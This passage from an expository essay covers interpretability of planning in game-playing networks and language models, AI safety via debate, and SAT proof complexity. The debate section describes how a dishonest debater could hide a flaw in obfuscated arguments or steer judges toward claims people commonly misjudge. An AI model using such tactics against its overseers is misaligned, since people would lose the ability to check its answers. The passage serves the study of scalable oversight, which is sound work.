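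The network still seemed to look ahead in these positions. The square of the third move mattered, as did the head in layer 12, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved. In 97% of cases, the network's value estimate was better for the correct move than for the one it chose. The search that supplies Leela's training targets also preferred the correct move in 99.4% of the puzzles, so the network wasn't being trained to play the wrong one.

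Most of the correct moves were checks or captures, but the network usually chose a quieter move. Sandmann and colleagues concluded that the late layers favour safe play. When the researchers adjusted the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This supports their explanation, but puzzle solutions are often sacrifices, so almost any change that favours aggressive play should help. In a broader set of puzzles, the same adjustment also solved 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Some of the improvement may therefore come from bolder play in general rather than from recovering a move the network had already found.

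The forgotten puzzles make it harder to explain the network's moves faithfully. A researcher could recover a correct line from the activations, show that it affects the output, and still be wrong to give it as the reason for the move.

### Search or learned patterns?

In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish a plan, which is a sequence of future actions, from search, which produces several plans, predicts their outcomes and picks the one with the highest value. They found good evidence of plans in the Sokoban network but little of search. They couldn't find where the network stored a plan's value, and the levels where extra waiting time helped most weren't the ones where a standard search program had to examine the most positions.

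The mechanism they described a year later looks more like search, because competing routes can be active at once and the network drops one of them. But it keeps the route with the stronger activation, which depends largely on how soon the route connects. In the test with partly built routes, this made it choose the longer one. Calling this search is reasonable if the word covers any process that builds and rejects alternatives, but not if search requires comparing predicted outcomes.

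The chess evidence is less clear. Jenner and colleagues studied only one line of play per puzzle. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The probes were less accurate for later moves, and for the seventh they were only somewhat better than probes on a random network. Cruz also examined 609 puzzles in which Leela rated two first moves about equally. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, so the choice seems to depend on the continuations of both. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, which breaks Leela's calculations into simpler pathways, also reports that the network considers several things in parallel.

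Even so, Cruz couldn't determine whether this is planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The head in layer 12 responds most strongly when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed, especially if checkmate follows. A network might learn to recognise such sequences from many similar games without learning a general way to work out the consequences of moves. Cruz suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, where familiar sequences would no longer be reliable.

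Bush and colleagues found that their Sokoban agent could adapt its plan when walls appeared or disappeared during a level. Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the part of their network that fixed the board size, then tested the network on levels made by other people. It solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than its training boards in both dimensions, and 221 of 486 that were no larger. The replacement part matched the original on only 77.9% of moves in ordinary levels, so it may have caused some of the failures.

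Bush and colleagues also report some evidence of planning in other small settings, with a different type of network playing Sokoban and the original type playing a simplified Pac-Man. They still consider it an open question whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

### Rhymes in language models

Language models may also plan, and rhyming couplets are a convenient way to test this. The second line has to end on a word that rhymes with the first, so a model might prepare for the rhyme before it starts that line. *What's the plan?* (2026) looks for information about the coming rhyme at the end of the first line, and for words in the second line that lead towards it. It reports evidence of such planning across 23 openly available models.

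However, a model may contain information about the rhyme without using it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) applied probes and activation patching to three families of models. The probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, and more clearly in larger models. But patching showed that only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on this information. The others kept using the rhyme word from the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the transfer of rhyme information to the line break.

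*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) likewise found that larger Qwen-3 models do little planning at the start of the second line. In its example, features linked to the end of a line become active only about halfway through it. Choosing a rhyme in advance also requires much less planning than solving a Sokoban level, since the model prepares for one word rather than a long sequence of dependent actions.

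*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to recover whole routes from the activations of a language model that navigates a grid. Its decoder predicts every step at once from the same activations. If the decoder predicted one step at a time, it could work out later steps from its earlier predictions, and researchers might mistake the decoder's output for the language model's plan.

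## Debate: checking one line of an argument too large to read

The methods described so far try to extract the reasons for an answer from a search tree or a network. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to check an answer without extracting those reasons. Two programs argue for different answers, and a person judges only the line of argument the programs end up following. The proposal was meant for training AI systems whose work is too complex for people to assess directly.

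Both programs see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and that program wins while the other loses. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, because then the best way to win would be to tell the truth.

### One game instead of the whole tree

Debate is modelled on the game of Go. When AlphaZero recommends a move, only a player of similar strength can assess it. But a second copy of AlphaZero can play its best countermove, the first copy can reply, and so on until the game ends and a novice can count the score.

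In the counter game, if one program claims that taking one counter from 100 wins and another disputes it, they can play the game out. The judge then watches 67 moves instead of reading all 8.6 billion lines of the winning strategy. If the first program had wrongly claimed that taking two counters wins, its opponent would also have taken two, leaving 96, and gone on to win. The judge only has to know the rules and see who takes the last counter. In Go, the judge would follow a single line of about 150 moves.

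One game isn't a proof, since it leaves out the opponent's other replies. The judge accepts the result because the opponent was trying to win and would have played a better reply if it had found one. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how good the opponent is at finding such replies. For example, two copies of KataGo might both overlook the encircling attack that beats it.

The same idea can apply to ordinary questions. In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes two weeks. Neither of them lists every advantage of both places. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bob's suggestion of Bali was enough to defeat her original answer.

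### Why a limited judge can settle any problem in PSPACE

Irving and colleagues showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Each extra statement lets the judge settle harder problems. Without any debate, the judge can answer only what it can work out alone. If Alice may make one statement, she can supply a certificate, which covers the problems in NP. If Bob may then reply, Alice needs a statement that survives every possible reply. A longer debate about a question q asks whether

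∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here H is the judge's verdict, ∃ means "Alice has a statement such that" and ∀ means "whatever Bob replies". Every problem in PSPACE can take this form with polynomially many statements.

Counting primes shows how so few statements can be enough. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16, when there are really six. In each round she splits her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob picks the half he disputes:

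| Range | Alice's total | Alice's split | True split | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 4 + 3 | 4 + 2 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 + 1 | 1 + 1 | 8–11 |
| 8–11 | 2 | 1 + 1 | 0 + 1 | 8–9 |
| 8–9 | 1 | 0 + 1 | 0 + 0 | 9 |

The judge checks Alice's additions and then checks whether 9 is prime. If a total is false, at least one of its halves is false too, so Bob always has something to dispute. If Alice's total is true, she can give true halves every time, and Bob will never find an error. The range halves in each round, so a dispute about the first 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, about 10³⁰, takes 100 rounds.

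The same trick works for any computation with limited memory. A computer whose complete state fits in m bits has at most 2^m states, so within 2^m steps it must either stop or repeat a state. Alice claims that it ends with "yes" and gives its state at the halfway point. Bob disputes one half, and Alice gives the state at the midpoint of that half. They repeat this for about m rounds, until they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

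This argument assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve all of PSPACE.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Language models in 2018 were too weak for a real debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network trained to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen nonzero pixels, which it did with 59.4% accuracy. Two programs that could see the whole image each named a digit, one truthfully and one falsely. They took turns revealing pixels, which they chose using MCTS, until the judge had six. The judge then picked one of the two digits.

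The honest program won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to succeed. With four pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. The honest program won much less often when the liar did not have to commit to a digit and any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar. It then won 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

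The lies that worked often passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. This was probably because the programs could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest one couldn't show the gap that rules out an 8. A debater can know the truth and still lose if the rules exclude the evidence for it. The experiment was easier than a debate in words, since neither program could lie about a pixel.

### Tests with people and language models

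*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more realistic test with 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of claims about little-known technologies, such as mirror life. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Some judges read a debate, while others questioned a single adviser who might be defending the wrong answer, a setup called consultancy.

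Debate raised judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate percentages are consistent with 92 people giving 38 correct answers before the debate and 53 after. That is good evidence that debate moved judges towards the correct answers, but 92 people guessing with a 50% chance of being right would score at least 57.6% about 9% of the time. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. Combining the judges' answers, with more weight given to confident ones, produced the highest accuracy, 65.3%.

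Models were less consistent judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but cut the accuracy of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found better results on disputed factual claims, with debate beating consultancy for every type of judge. Models given human-like personas reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for people.

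Carro and colleagues also review earlier experiments, in which debate helped when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. Without such an advantage, it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. The debaters may not need to compete. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), weak model judges were more accurate with a collaborative protocol for resolving disagreements than with debate in 10 of 12 conditions.

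### Does "because otherwise I lose" explain a move?

Even a correct verdict may leave the judge with little idea why a move is good. *Limits to Legibility* (Kulveit, 2022) argues that AlphaGo's tree search is naturally readable, because its argument is a sequence of board positions, while the network's evaluation is more like a feeling built up over a huge number of games. AlphaGo could therefore show someone part of its reasoning but not the most important part. It could also pick a few lines of play that agree with the network's evaluation, which might convince a person but would explain the evaluation only superficially.

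A commenter on *Limits to Legibility* objected that a tree and a network are both too large to read. The reply was that a tree breaks into readable sequences and can be pruned to a manageable size, whereas a network's arithmetic can't. The reply is right about single lines, since a player knows what each move does but doesn't know what a single multiplication in a network means. The argument about pruning is weaker, because pruning can remove the countermove that refutes a move. The work on AlphaZero and Sokoban also shows that parts of a network can be readable, but only after a lot of effort.

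Another commenter suggested that a user could propose a different move to AlphaGo, which would then play against itself from that position. The explanation would always be that AlphaGo loses when it plays that way. The commenter uses a chess engine like this for puzzles, trying moves until the reason becomes clear, such as a bishop that blocks the attack. But the engine only shows that one move is better than another, and the person has to work out the general lesson.

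This works well when the refutation is short. In Go, as another commenter pointed out, it can take a hundred moves to see why a move was good, and the difference may be only two points. "Because otherwise I lose" is a reason to reject the alternative, but it teaches a player little that would help in another position. Debate partly answers Kulveit's worry about hand-picked lines, because an opponent chooses half the moves, but it doesn't make the network's evaluation easier to understand.

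### When neither side can find the flaw

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half was false. A real debater might know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the obfuscated arguments problem, after it came up in experiments.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to confirm that the number has factors, but no known fast method finds them. Alice splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If only one claim is false in each round and Bob has to guess for ten rounds, his chance of reaching the error is one in 10¹⁰. Judging enough debates to catch Alice would take about as long as reading the whole tree.

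Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, shift the burden of finding an error onto Alice:

1. Alice answers the question and splits her argument into sub-claims.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each sub-claim is true.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. She splits that sub-claim, and Bob estimates the new pieces. Alice scores points if his new estimates contradict his old one in the direction she predicted.
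5. In the last round, a person's judgement replaces Bob's estimates.

If one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error falls to about 0.01. Alice therefore gains almost nothing by making an argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

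Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. First, an honest Alice can secure a minimum average score against any Bob on most questions if she can answer all her own sub-claims and her argument is stable. Second, for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average score low using only moderately more computation than she does, even if her argument isn't stable. A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition of stability because the earlier definition had caused an error in the main theorem.

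An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each sub-claim by at most ε changes the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective, and Alice claims that most did. At least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 studies were favourable, one mistake would be enough, and ρ would be 50.

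The guarantees are also averages over many questions, and the proof that a suitable Bob exists doesn't give a practical way to train one. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with a simpler protocol. Bob can win at once by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument, so he doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false. Over d rounds, he catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever the question. With 99 sub-claims per round and three rounds, the full tree would have 970,299 claims at the bottom. If ρ = 4, Bob's chance of catching a false answer in one debate is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching Alice.

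Exhaustive searches don't benefit in the same way, because a proof that a SAT problem has no solution needs every branch to fail. Li and colleagues show that when a claim needs all of its q sub-claims to be true, ρ equals q. The chance of catching an error is then no better than if Bob picked a branch at random. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical claims and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

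Every version still ends with a person's judgement. If people tend to make the same mistake about some claim, a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards that claim. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists this as an open problem and describes every existing debate protocol as insufficient in some way.

### Accepting an answer without understanding it

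A judge can have good reason to accept an answer without understanding it. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. The debaters might agree that left adjoints are unique and that a certain construction is a left adjoint, but disagree about whether the construction is unique. The judge can see that it must be unique without knowing what a left adjoint is. Irving and colleagues weren't sure that people could do this reliably, or that they could follow a debate of 100 statements if they understood only three at a time.

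Similarly, after 100 rounds, the judge of the prime-counting debate has good reason to accept or reject Alice's total, but has learned nothing that would help count the primes in the next range.

Carro and colleagues came closest to testing whether judges learn something they can reuse. One group read a debate about a claim and then judged a different claim on the same topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 67%, so they may have done no better than guessing.

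## The pigeonhole principle: how a new definition shortens a proof

Debate helps least with exhaustive searches, but introducing a new definition can make some of their proofs far shorter. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, the fact that n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. A person can see this by counting, but a SAT solver has only true/false variables to work with, and its proof grows exponentially with n.

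### Four pigeons and three holes

Call the pigeons A, B, C and D, and number the holes 1 to 3. The variable A1 is true if pigeon A is in hole 1, so there are 12 variables. With ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", the conditions, or clauses, are:

- Every pigeon has a hole: A1 ∨ A2 ∨ A3, and the same for B, C and D. This takes 4 clauses.
- No two pigeons share a hole: ¬A1 ∨ ¬B1, and so on for all six pairs of pigeons in each of the three holes. This takes 18 clauses.

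A modern solver guesses values and follows their consequences until a clause fails. Suppose it guesses A1 and then B2. C and D can't use hole 1 or 2, so both must be in hole 3, which breaks the clause ¬C3 ∨ ¬D3. The solver then works out what went wrong using the resolution rule, which combines two clauses that disagree about one variable:

from D1 ∨ D2 ∨ D3 and ¬C3 ∨ ¬D3, derive D1 ∨ D2 ∨ ¬C3

The new clause holds whether D3 is true or false. If D3 is false, the first clause requires D1 or D2, and if D3 is true, the second requires ¬C3. Three more steps, using C's clause and two of the clauses for hole 2, give ¬B2 ∨ C1 ∨ D1, which means that if B is in hole 2, then C or D is in hole 1. The solver keeps this learned clause, which holds wherever A is.

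One possible run has six conflicts:

| Guesses at the conflict | What the solver learns |
|---|---|
| A1, B2 | ¬B2 ∨ C1 ∨ D1 |
| A1 | ¬A1 |
| A2, B1 | ¬B1 ∨ C2 ∨ D2 |
| A2 | ¬A2 |
| B1 | ¬B1 |
| None | There is no solution |

Each learned clause stands for a few resolution steps, so the whole run amounts to a resolution proof. Buss, Chung and colleagues (2024) note in *Extended Resolution Clause Learning via Dual Implication Points* that the link also works in reverse. Solvers of this kind are no more powerful than resolution, so they take a long time on any formula that has only long resolution proofs.

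### Haken's theorem

In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle is exponentially long in n, however well the solver guesses. *Exponential Resolution Lower Bounds for Weak Pigeonhole Principle and Perfect Matching Formulas* (2019) calls his technique bottleneck counting. Paul Beame and Toniann Pitassi published a simpler argument in 1996, which goes roughly like this:

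1. Every proof contains a very wide clause. Each starting clause depends on at most one pigeon's need for a hole, while the final contradiction depends on all n + 1. Somewhere in between is a clause that depends on between a third and two-thirds of the pigeons. For any pigeon in this group, some arrangement leaves only that pigeon homeless and makes the clause false. If the homeless pigeon takes the hole of a pigeon outside the group, the clause has to become true, so it must mention that hole together with one of the two pigeons. There are so many possible swaps that the clause must mention a fixed fraction of all the pigeon-and-hole pairs.
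2. There are exponentially many wide clauses. Some pair must appear in a fixed fraction of them. Putting that pigeon in that hole makes all those clauses true, so they drop out of the proof. If there were too few wide clauses, repeating this would remove them all while most pigeons still had no hole. That would leave a proof of a smaller pigeonhole problem with no wide clause, which contradicts step 1.

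A clause can express only that at least one item on a list is true. Resolution therefore has no short way to state how many pigeons are in a group of holes, although a person would use that count.

Adding more pigeons makes the problem look more obviously impossible, but it doesn't make short resolution proofs possible. Raz's *P ≠ NP, Propositional Proof Complexity, and Resolution Lower Bounds* describes a bound that holds for any number of pigeons, even a million in ten holes. With n holes, the proof length is at least 2 to the power n^(1/3), up to a constant factor. More powerful rules don't always help either. Braun's *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (2026) studies a version that writes each pigeon's hole as a binary number and allows proof steps about whether sums are odd or even. With substantial help from Claude and GPT models, Braun proved that these proofs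 are also enormous. For 2³² holes, the smallest case the theorem covers, they need more than e¹²⁸ lines, or about 4 × 10⁵⁵.

### Cook's definition

In 1976 Stephen Cook gave a short proof by adding definitions to resolution, a combination that theorists call extended resolution. Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, write his definition as

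x′ₚₕ ↔ xₚₕ ∨ (xₙₕ ∧ xₚₙ)

Here xₚₕ means that pigeon p is in hole h, ∧ means "and", ↔ means "exactly when", and n stands for both the last pigeon and the last hole. For the four pigeons, the last ones are D and hole 3, so the definitions for A are:

- A1′ ↔ A1 ∨ (D1 ∧ A3)
- A2′ ↔ A2 ∨ (D2 ∧ A3)

B and C get the same treatment. The idea is to remove D and hole 3, and to move any pigeon that was in hole 3 into the hole D has left. The six new variables then describe three pigeons and two holes, and they obey the original rules:

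- Every pigeon still has a hole. If A1′ and A2′ were both false, A couldn't be in hole 1 or 2, so it would be in hole 3. D couldn't be in hole 1 or 2 either, because A would then have moved there. A and D would both be in hole 3, which the original clauses forbid.
- No two pigeons share a hole. Suppose A1′ and B1′ are both true. If A and B were both in hole 1 to begin with, they broke a rule. If only one of them was, it shared hole 1 with D. If neither was, both came from hole 3.

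A second round removes C and hole 2. Its definitions are A1″ ↔ A1′ ∨ (C1′ ∧ A2′) and B1″ ↔ B1′ ∨ (C1′ ∧ B2′). Now A and B must both be in hole 1, but they can't share it, so the proof is finished.

The definitions are safe to add because they add no restrictions on where the pigeons can go. Any solution to the original formula determines the values of the new variables.

For a problem this small, they aren't worth the trouble. Cook's proof adds 52 clauses, while the solver's run above adds six, counting the final contradiction. The advantage comes later. Grosof and colleagues found that proofs from two leading solvers, CaDiCaL and Kissat, grew exponentially and were far longer than Cook's once there were more than ten holes. They also shortened Cook's proof by adding variables that mean "none of these three pigeons is in this hole", which saves comparing every pair of pigeons. Their formulas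 give these lengths:

| Holes | Clauses in the problem | Clauses added by Cook's proof | Clauses added by the shorter proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22 | 52 | 39 |
| 10 | 561 | 3,685 | 2,092 |
| 20 | 4,221 | 49,420 | 18,307 |
| 100 | 505,101 | 26,169,100 | 2,456,527 |

For n holes, the length of Cook's proof grows like n⁴/4 and that of the shorter proof like 5n³/2. When n is large, doubling it makes Cook's proof about 16 times as long, whereas it would square the length of a proof that grew like 2ⁿ.

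The proof is shorter because a complicated condition can be referred to by name. Written out in the original variables, A1″ has nine entries, and each further round triples the number. With 100 holes, a variable in the last round stands for a formula with 3⁹⁹ entries, about 10⁴⁷, but this formula never has to be written out. The right definition can therefore avoid exponential growth, as "multiple of three" did in the counter game. A person can also use Cook's argument for any number of pigeons, because the story about moving one pigeon is the same every time.

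### Why solvers seldom find such definitions

If NP and coNP differ, some impossible formulas have no short proof, whatever definitions a solver adds. Even when a good definition exists, the solver has to find it among an unlimited number of others. The simplest kind makes a new variable mean "a or b", where a and b are existing variables or their negations. With 12 variables there are 264 of these, and every new variable adds more. The first round of Cook's proof for four pigeons uses 12 such definitions, and there are about 8 × 10³² ways to choose 12 one after another.

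Choosing the steps is hard even without definitions. Atserias and Müller (2019), in *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, proved that finding a resolution proof at most polynomially longer than the shortest one is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. They take any SAT problem F with three switches per rule and build a second formula, which roughly encodes the claim that F has a resolution refutation of a certain length. If F has a solution, the second formula has a short resolution refutation, because the solution would make every line of F's refutation true, including the last line, an empty clause, which can't be true. If F has no solution, the second formula has no short resolution refutation. A program that could quickly find such proofs would therefore reveal whether F has a solution.

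For proof systems with definitions, the evidence that short proofs are hard to find comes from cryptography. Atserias and Müller cite a result by Jan Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák about Extended Frege, a system about as powerful as extended resolution. If RSA encryption is secure, no efficient method can find nearly shortest proofs in Extended Frege. Like other hardness results, this one concerns only the worst cases.

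### Variables that programs add

The most successful automatic method, bounded variable addition, adds a variable when doing so makes the formula smaller. Suppose six pigeons, A to F, could each go in hole 1. Nine clauses prevent any of A, B and C from sharing it with any of D, E and F. The method can replace these nine clauses with six by adding a variable x. Three of the new clauses make x true if A, B or C is in the hole, and the other three make x false if D, E or F is.

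Size isn't the only thing that matters. Haberlandt, Green and Heule (2023), in *Effective Auxiliary Variables via Structured Reencoding*, tested the method on packing colourings, in which two squares of a grid can both have colour c only if they are more than c steps apart. They let it add just one variable, and changed only how it chose between equally good options:

| How the method broke ties | Clauses | Time to solve |
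|---|---|---|
| No variable added | 10,688 | 591 seconds |
| By the original order of the variables | 9,819 | 106 seconds |
| By a random order | 9,819 | 429 seconds |
| By how closely variables are connected | 9,819 | 213 seconds |

The new variable stood for a compact region of the grid in the original order, but for scattered squares in a random order. The rule based on connections partly recovers the regions from the formula itself. Out of 29,402 formulas, a solver solved 22,173 with this rule and 21,602 without added variables. With the rule, it also solved some pigeonhole problems that the other versions couldn't.

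People have learned from these variables too. Subercaseaux and Heule (2023), in *The Packing Chromatic Number of the Infinite Square Grid is 15*, inspected the variables the program had added and found that many of them meant "some square in this region has this colour". They then designed their own version, using plus-shaped regions of five squares. On one test problem, their version had nearly twice as many clauses as the program's (7,548 compared with 3,928), but a 128-core machine solved it in 6.7 seconds instead of 18. The original formula took 26.2 seconds.

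The new version helped the two researchers prove that 14 colours aren't enough for an infinite grid, which settled a question open since 2002. It was only one of several improvements, but they had read a program's definitions, understood the idea behind them, and used it in solving a problem about 100 times harder than their previous one. That is much better evidence of understanding than a high rating for an explanation.

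Bounded variable addition has limits that no tie-breaking rule can overcome. *Automated Reencoding Meets Graph Theory* (Przybocki, Subercaseaux and Heule, 2026) proves that the method needs at least 3n − 6 clauses to express the condition "at most one of these n variables is true", which can be written in about 2n. The method also runs before the search starts, so it can't use the conflicts that the search finds. Buss and colleagues built a solver that adds variables during the search, when a conflict depends on a pair of facts that one new variable could replace. It did very well on a few families of artificial problems but didn't systematically improve results on competition problems.

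Coding agents can now write a separate solver for each family of problems. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write solvers for 189 families, at an average cost of $37 per solver. On 31 pigeonhole formulas that the agent hadn't seen, the best general solver solved 23. The agent's solver solved 22 when it had to write its proofs in DRAT, the standard format, but its solvers for two more expressive formats solved 30 each. One of these formats lets a proof add up inequalities, which is close to how a person would count. With n + 1 pigeons and n holes, every pigeon occupies at least one hole, so the total number of placements is at least n + 1, but every hole holds at most one pigeon, so the total is at most n.

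Green and colleagues found that the agents' solvers used known techniques rather than new algorithms. The agents were good at recognising a disguised pigeonhole problem and applying an already published argument, which is a different skill from inventing Cook's definition.

### Stating a lemma once

Since 2016, the main track of the annual SAT Competition has required solvers to prove it when they report that a formula has no solution. A DRAT proof is a list of clauses to add or delete, ending with the empty clause. The checker accepts an added clause if it passes either of two tests:

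- Assuming that the clause is false leads straight to a contradiction. For ¬B2 ∨ C1 ∨ D1, the checker sets B2 to true and C1 and D1 to false. This forces both C and D into hole 3, so the clause passes.
- Adding the clause can't turn a solvable formula into an unsolvable one. The checker picks one entry in the clause, resolves the clause with every existing clause that contains the opposite entry, and applies the first test to each result. Clauses that define a new variable pass this test, so DRAT proofs can use extended resolution.

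A DRAT proof can reuse a clause it has already derived, but only for the same variables. If the same argument applies to 20 groups of variables, the proof has to repeat it 20 times. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, November 2026) introduced DRATL, an extension that lets a proof define a lemma with placeholders and apply it to many groups.

Their program converts the result back into ordinary DRAT, so existing checkers can still verify it, and includes the lemma's proof only once. It adds variables that, in effect, make the placeholders copy the first group for which the lemma fails. But the lemma's proof shows that the lemma holds for that group, so there can be no first failure, and the lemma holds for every group.

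One test asks for a colouring of a 10 × 10 board with ten colours, in which no two squares a queen's move apart have the same colour. No such colouring exists. The ten squares in a row must all have different colours, so every colour must appear in the row. This is a pigeonhole argument, and the lemma that captures it uses the shorter version of Cook's proof. Bryant and colleagues applied it to every row, every column and both long diagonals. Another test involved Mycielski graphs, networks that contain no triangles but still need many colours:

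| Part of the proof | Clauses without shared lemmas | Clauses with shared lemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Every colour appears in each line of the 10 × 10 board | 427,240 | 9,773 |
| Seven colours aren't enough for the Mycielski graph M₈ | 1,653,905 | 248,343 |

CaDiCaL failed to solve the queen problem in an hour, but solved it in 12.5 seconds once the facts about colours were added. The speedup comes from these facts, and the lemma format reduces the work needed to prove them. The solver still had to find the rest of the proof, so the complete proof has 403,613 clauses, about half as many as it would have if the argument were repeated for each colour in each line.

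The third test was a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, which dominoes can't cover. A short explanation is that every domino covers one black and one white square, but both missing corners are the same colour. Kissat's proof for a 20 × 20 board has over 65 million clauses. Bryant and colleagues replaced the comparison of colours with counters that keep only the remainder after division by 3, and used lemmas to avoid repeating the arithmetic. For a 1,000 × 1,000 board, the lemmas shortened the proof by a factor of more than nine. But proofs for boards larger than about 384 × 384 still have over a million clauses, and checking became impractical beyond 420 × 420.

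DRATL also restricts how a proof can delete clauses and introduce definitions around its lemmas, but the proofs in the three tests were still short. The fixed number of placeholders in each lemma is a more serious limit for a human reader. The queen lemma needs 100 placeholders for a 10 × 10 board and 121 for an 11 × 11 board, so each size needs its own lemma and proof, whereas a person can prove the same fact once for all n. People also chose the lemmas in all three tests. Bryant and colleagues suggest that solvers could find lemmas by looking for repeated patterns of clauses, much as other programs learn them from large collections of proofs, but they haven't built such a solver.

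## The Pythagorean triples problem: a proof of 200 terabytes

People understood the pigeonhole principle long before anyone gave it to a SAT solver. The Pythagorean triples problem, however, was first solved by a SAT solver, and for ten years nobody could read the only known proof.

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether someone could colour every whole number red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for the answer. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that such a colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825, so the answer is no. A computer can check a colouring of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. Almost all the work went into showing that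 no colouring exists for the numbers up to 7,825.

### A million cases

The formula has one variable per number, which is true for red and false for blue. Each triple contributes two clauses, one requiring at least one red number and the other at least one blue. Only 6,494 of the numbers belong to a triple, and there are 9,472 triples. Heule and colleagues then proceeded as follows:

1. Simplify. If a number belongs to only one triple, the program drops that triple, because it can choose that number's colour last. Repeating this leaves 3,745 numbers. Swapping red and blue changes nothing, so the program also fixes the colour of 2520, which belongs to the most triples.
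2. Split. A "look-ahead" solver tries out colours for the remaining numbers, follows the consequences, and measures how many clauses shrink from three entries to two. It branches on a number for which both colours tighten the problem a lot. This produces a million cases, called cubes, each of which is a list of 12 to 49 colour choices.
3. Split again. The same method divides the million cubes into billions of smaller ones.
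4. Solve. A solver that learns clauses from its conflicts refutes the small cubes in turn, and reuses what it learned from one on the next.
5. Check the split. A solver proves that every possible colouring falls under one of the cubes.

Look-ahead is good at dividing a hard problem into cases, which clause learning can finish efficiently once short refutations exist. The computation took about 35,000 processor-hours, or two days on 800 cores. Heule and colleagues estimated that it would have taken about 300,000 with the solver's standard rule for choosing where to branch. They instead used a version of the rule whose constants they had adjusted by hand.

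### What the small certificate keeps

The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes in the DRAT format, which solvers use for refutations. Reading it at one character per second would take about six million years. Inquirer's *Math puzzle solved, but it will take 10 billion years to verify* put the reading time at 10 billion years, which would allow 26 minutes per character.

Ordinary compression reduced the proof to 14 terabytes. Heule and colleagues instead published a 68-gigabyte certificate that contains only the cubes. Because the cubes form a tree, the file stores just one colour choice for each cube. It leaves out the refutations, which a solver can regenerate in about 13,000 processor-hours. Checking them takes another 16,000.

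The certificate is nearly 3,000 times smaller than the proof because it replaces stored steps with instructions for recomputing them. It lists the cases but not why each one fails, so a person would learn even less from it than from the full proof.

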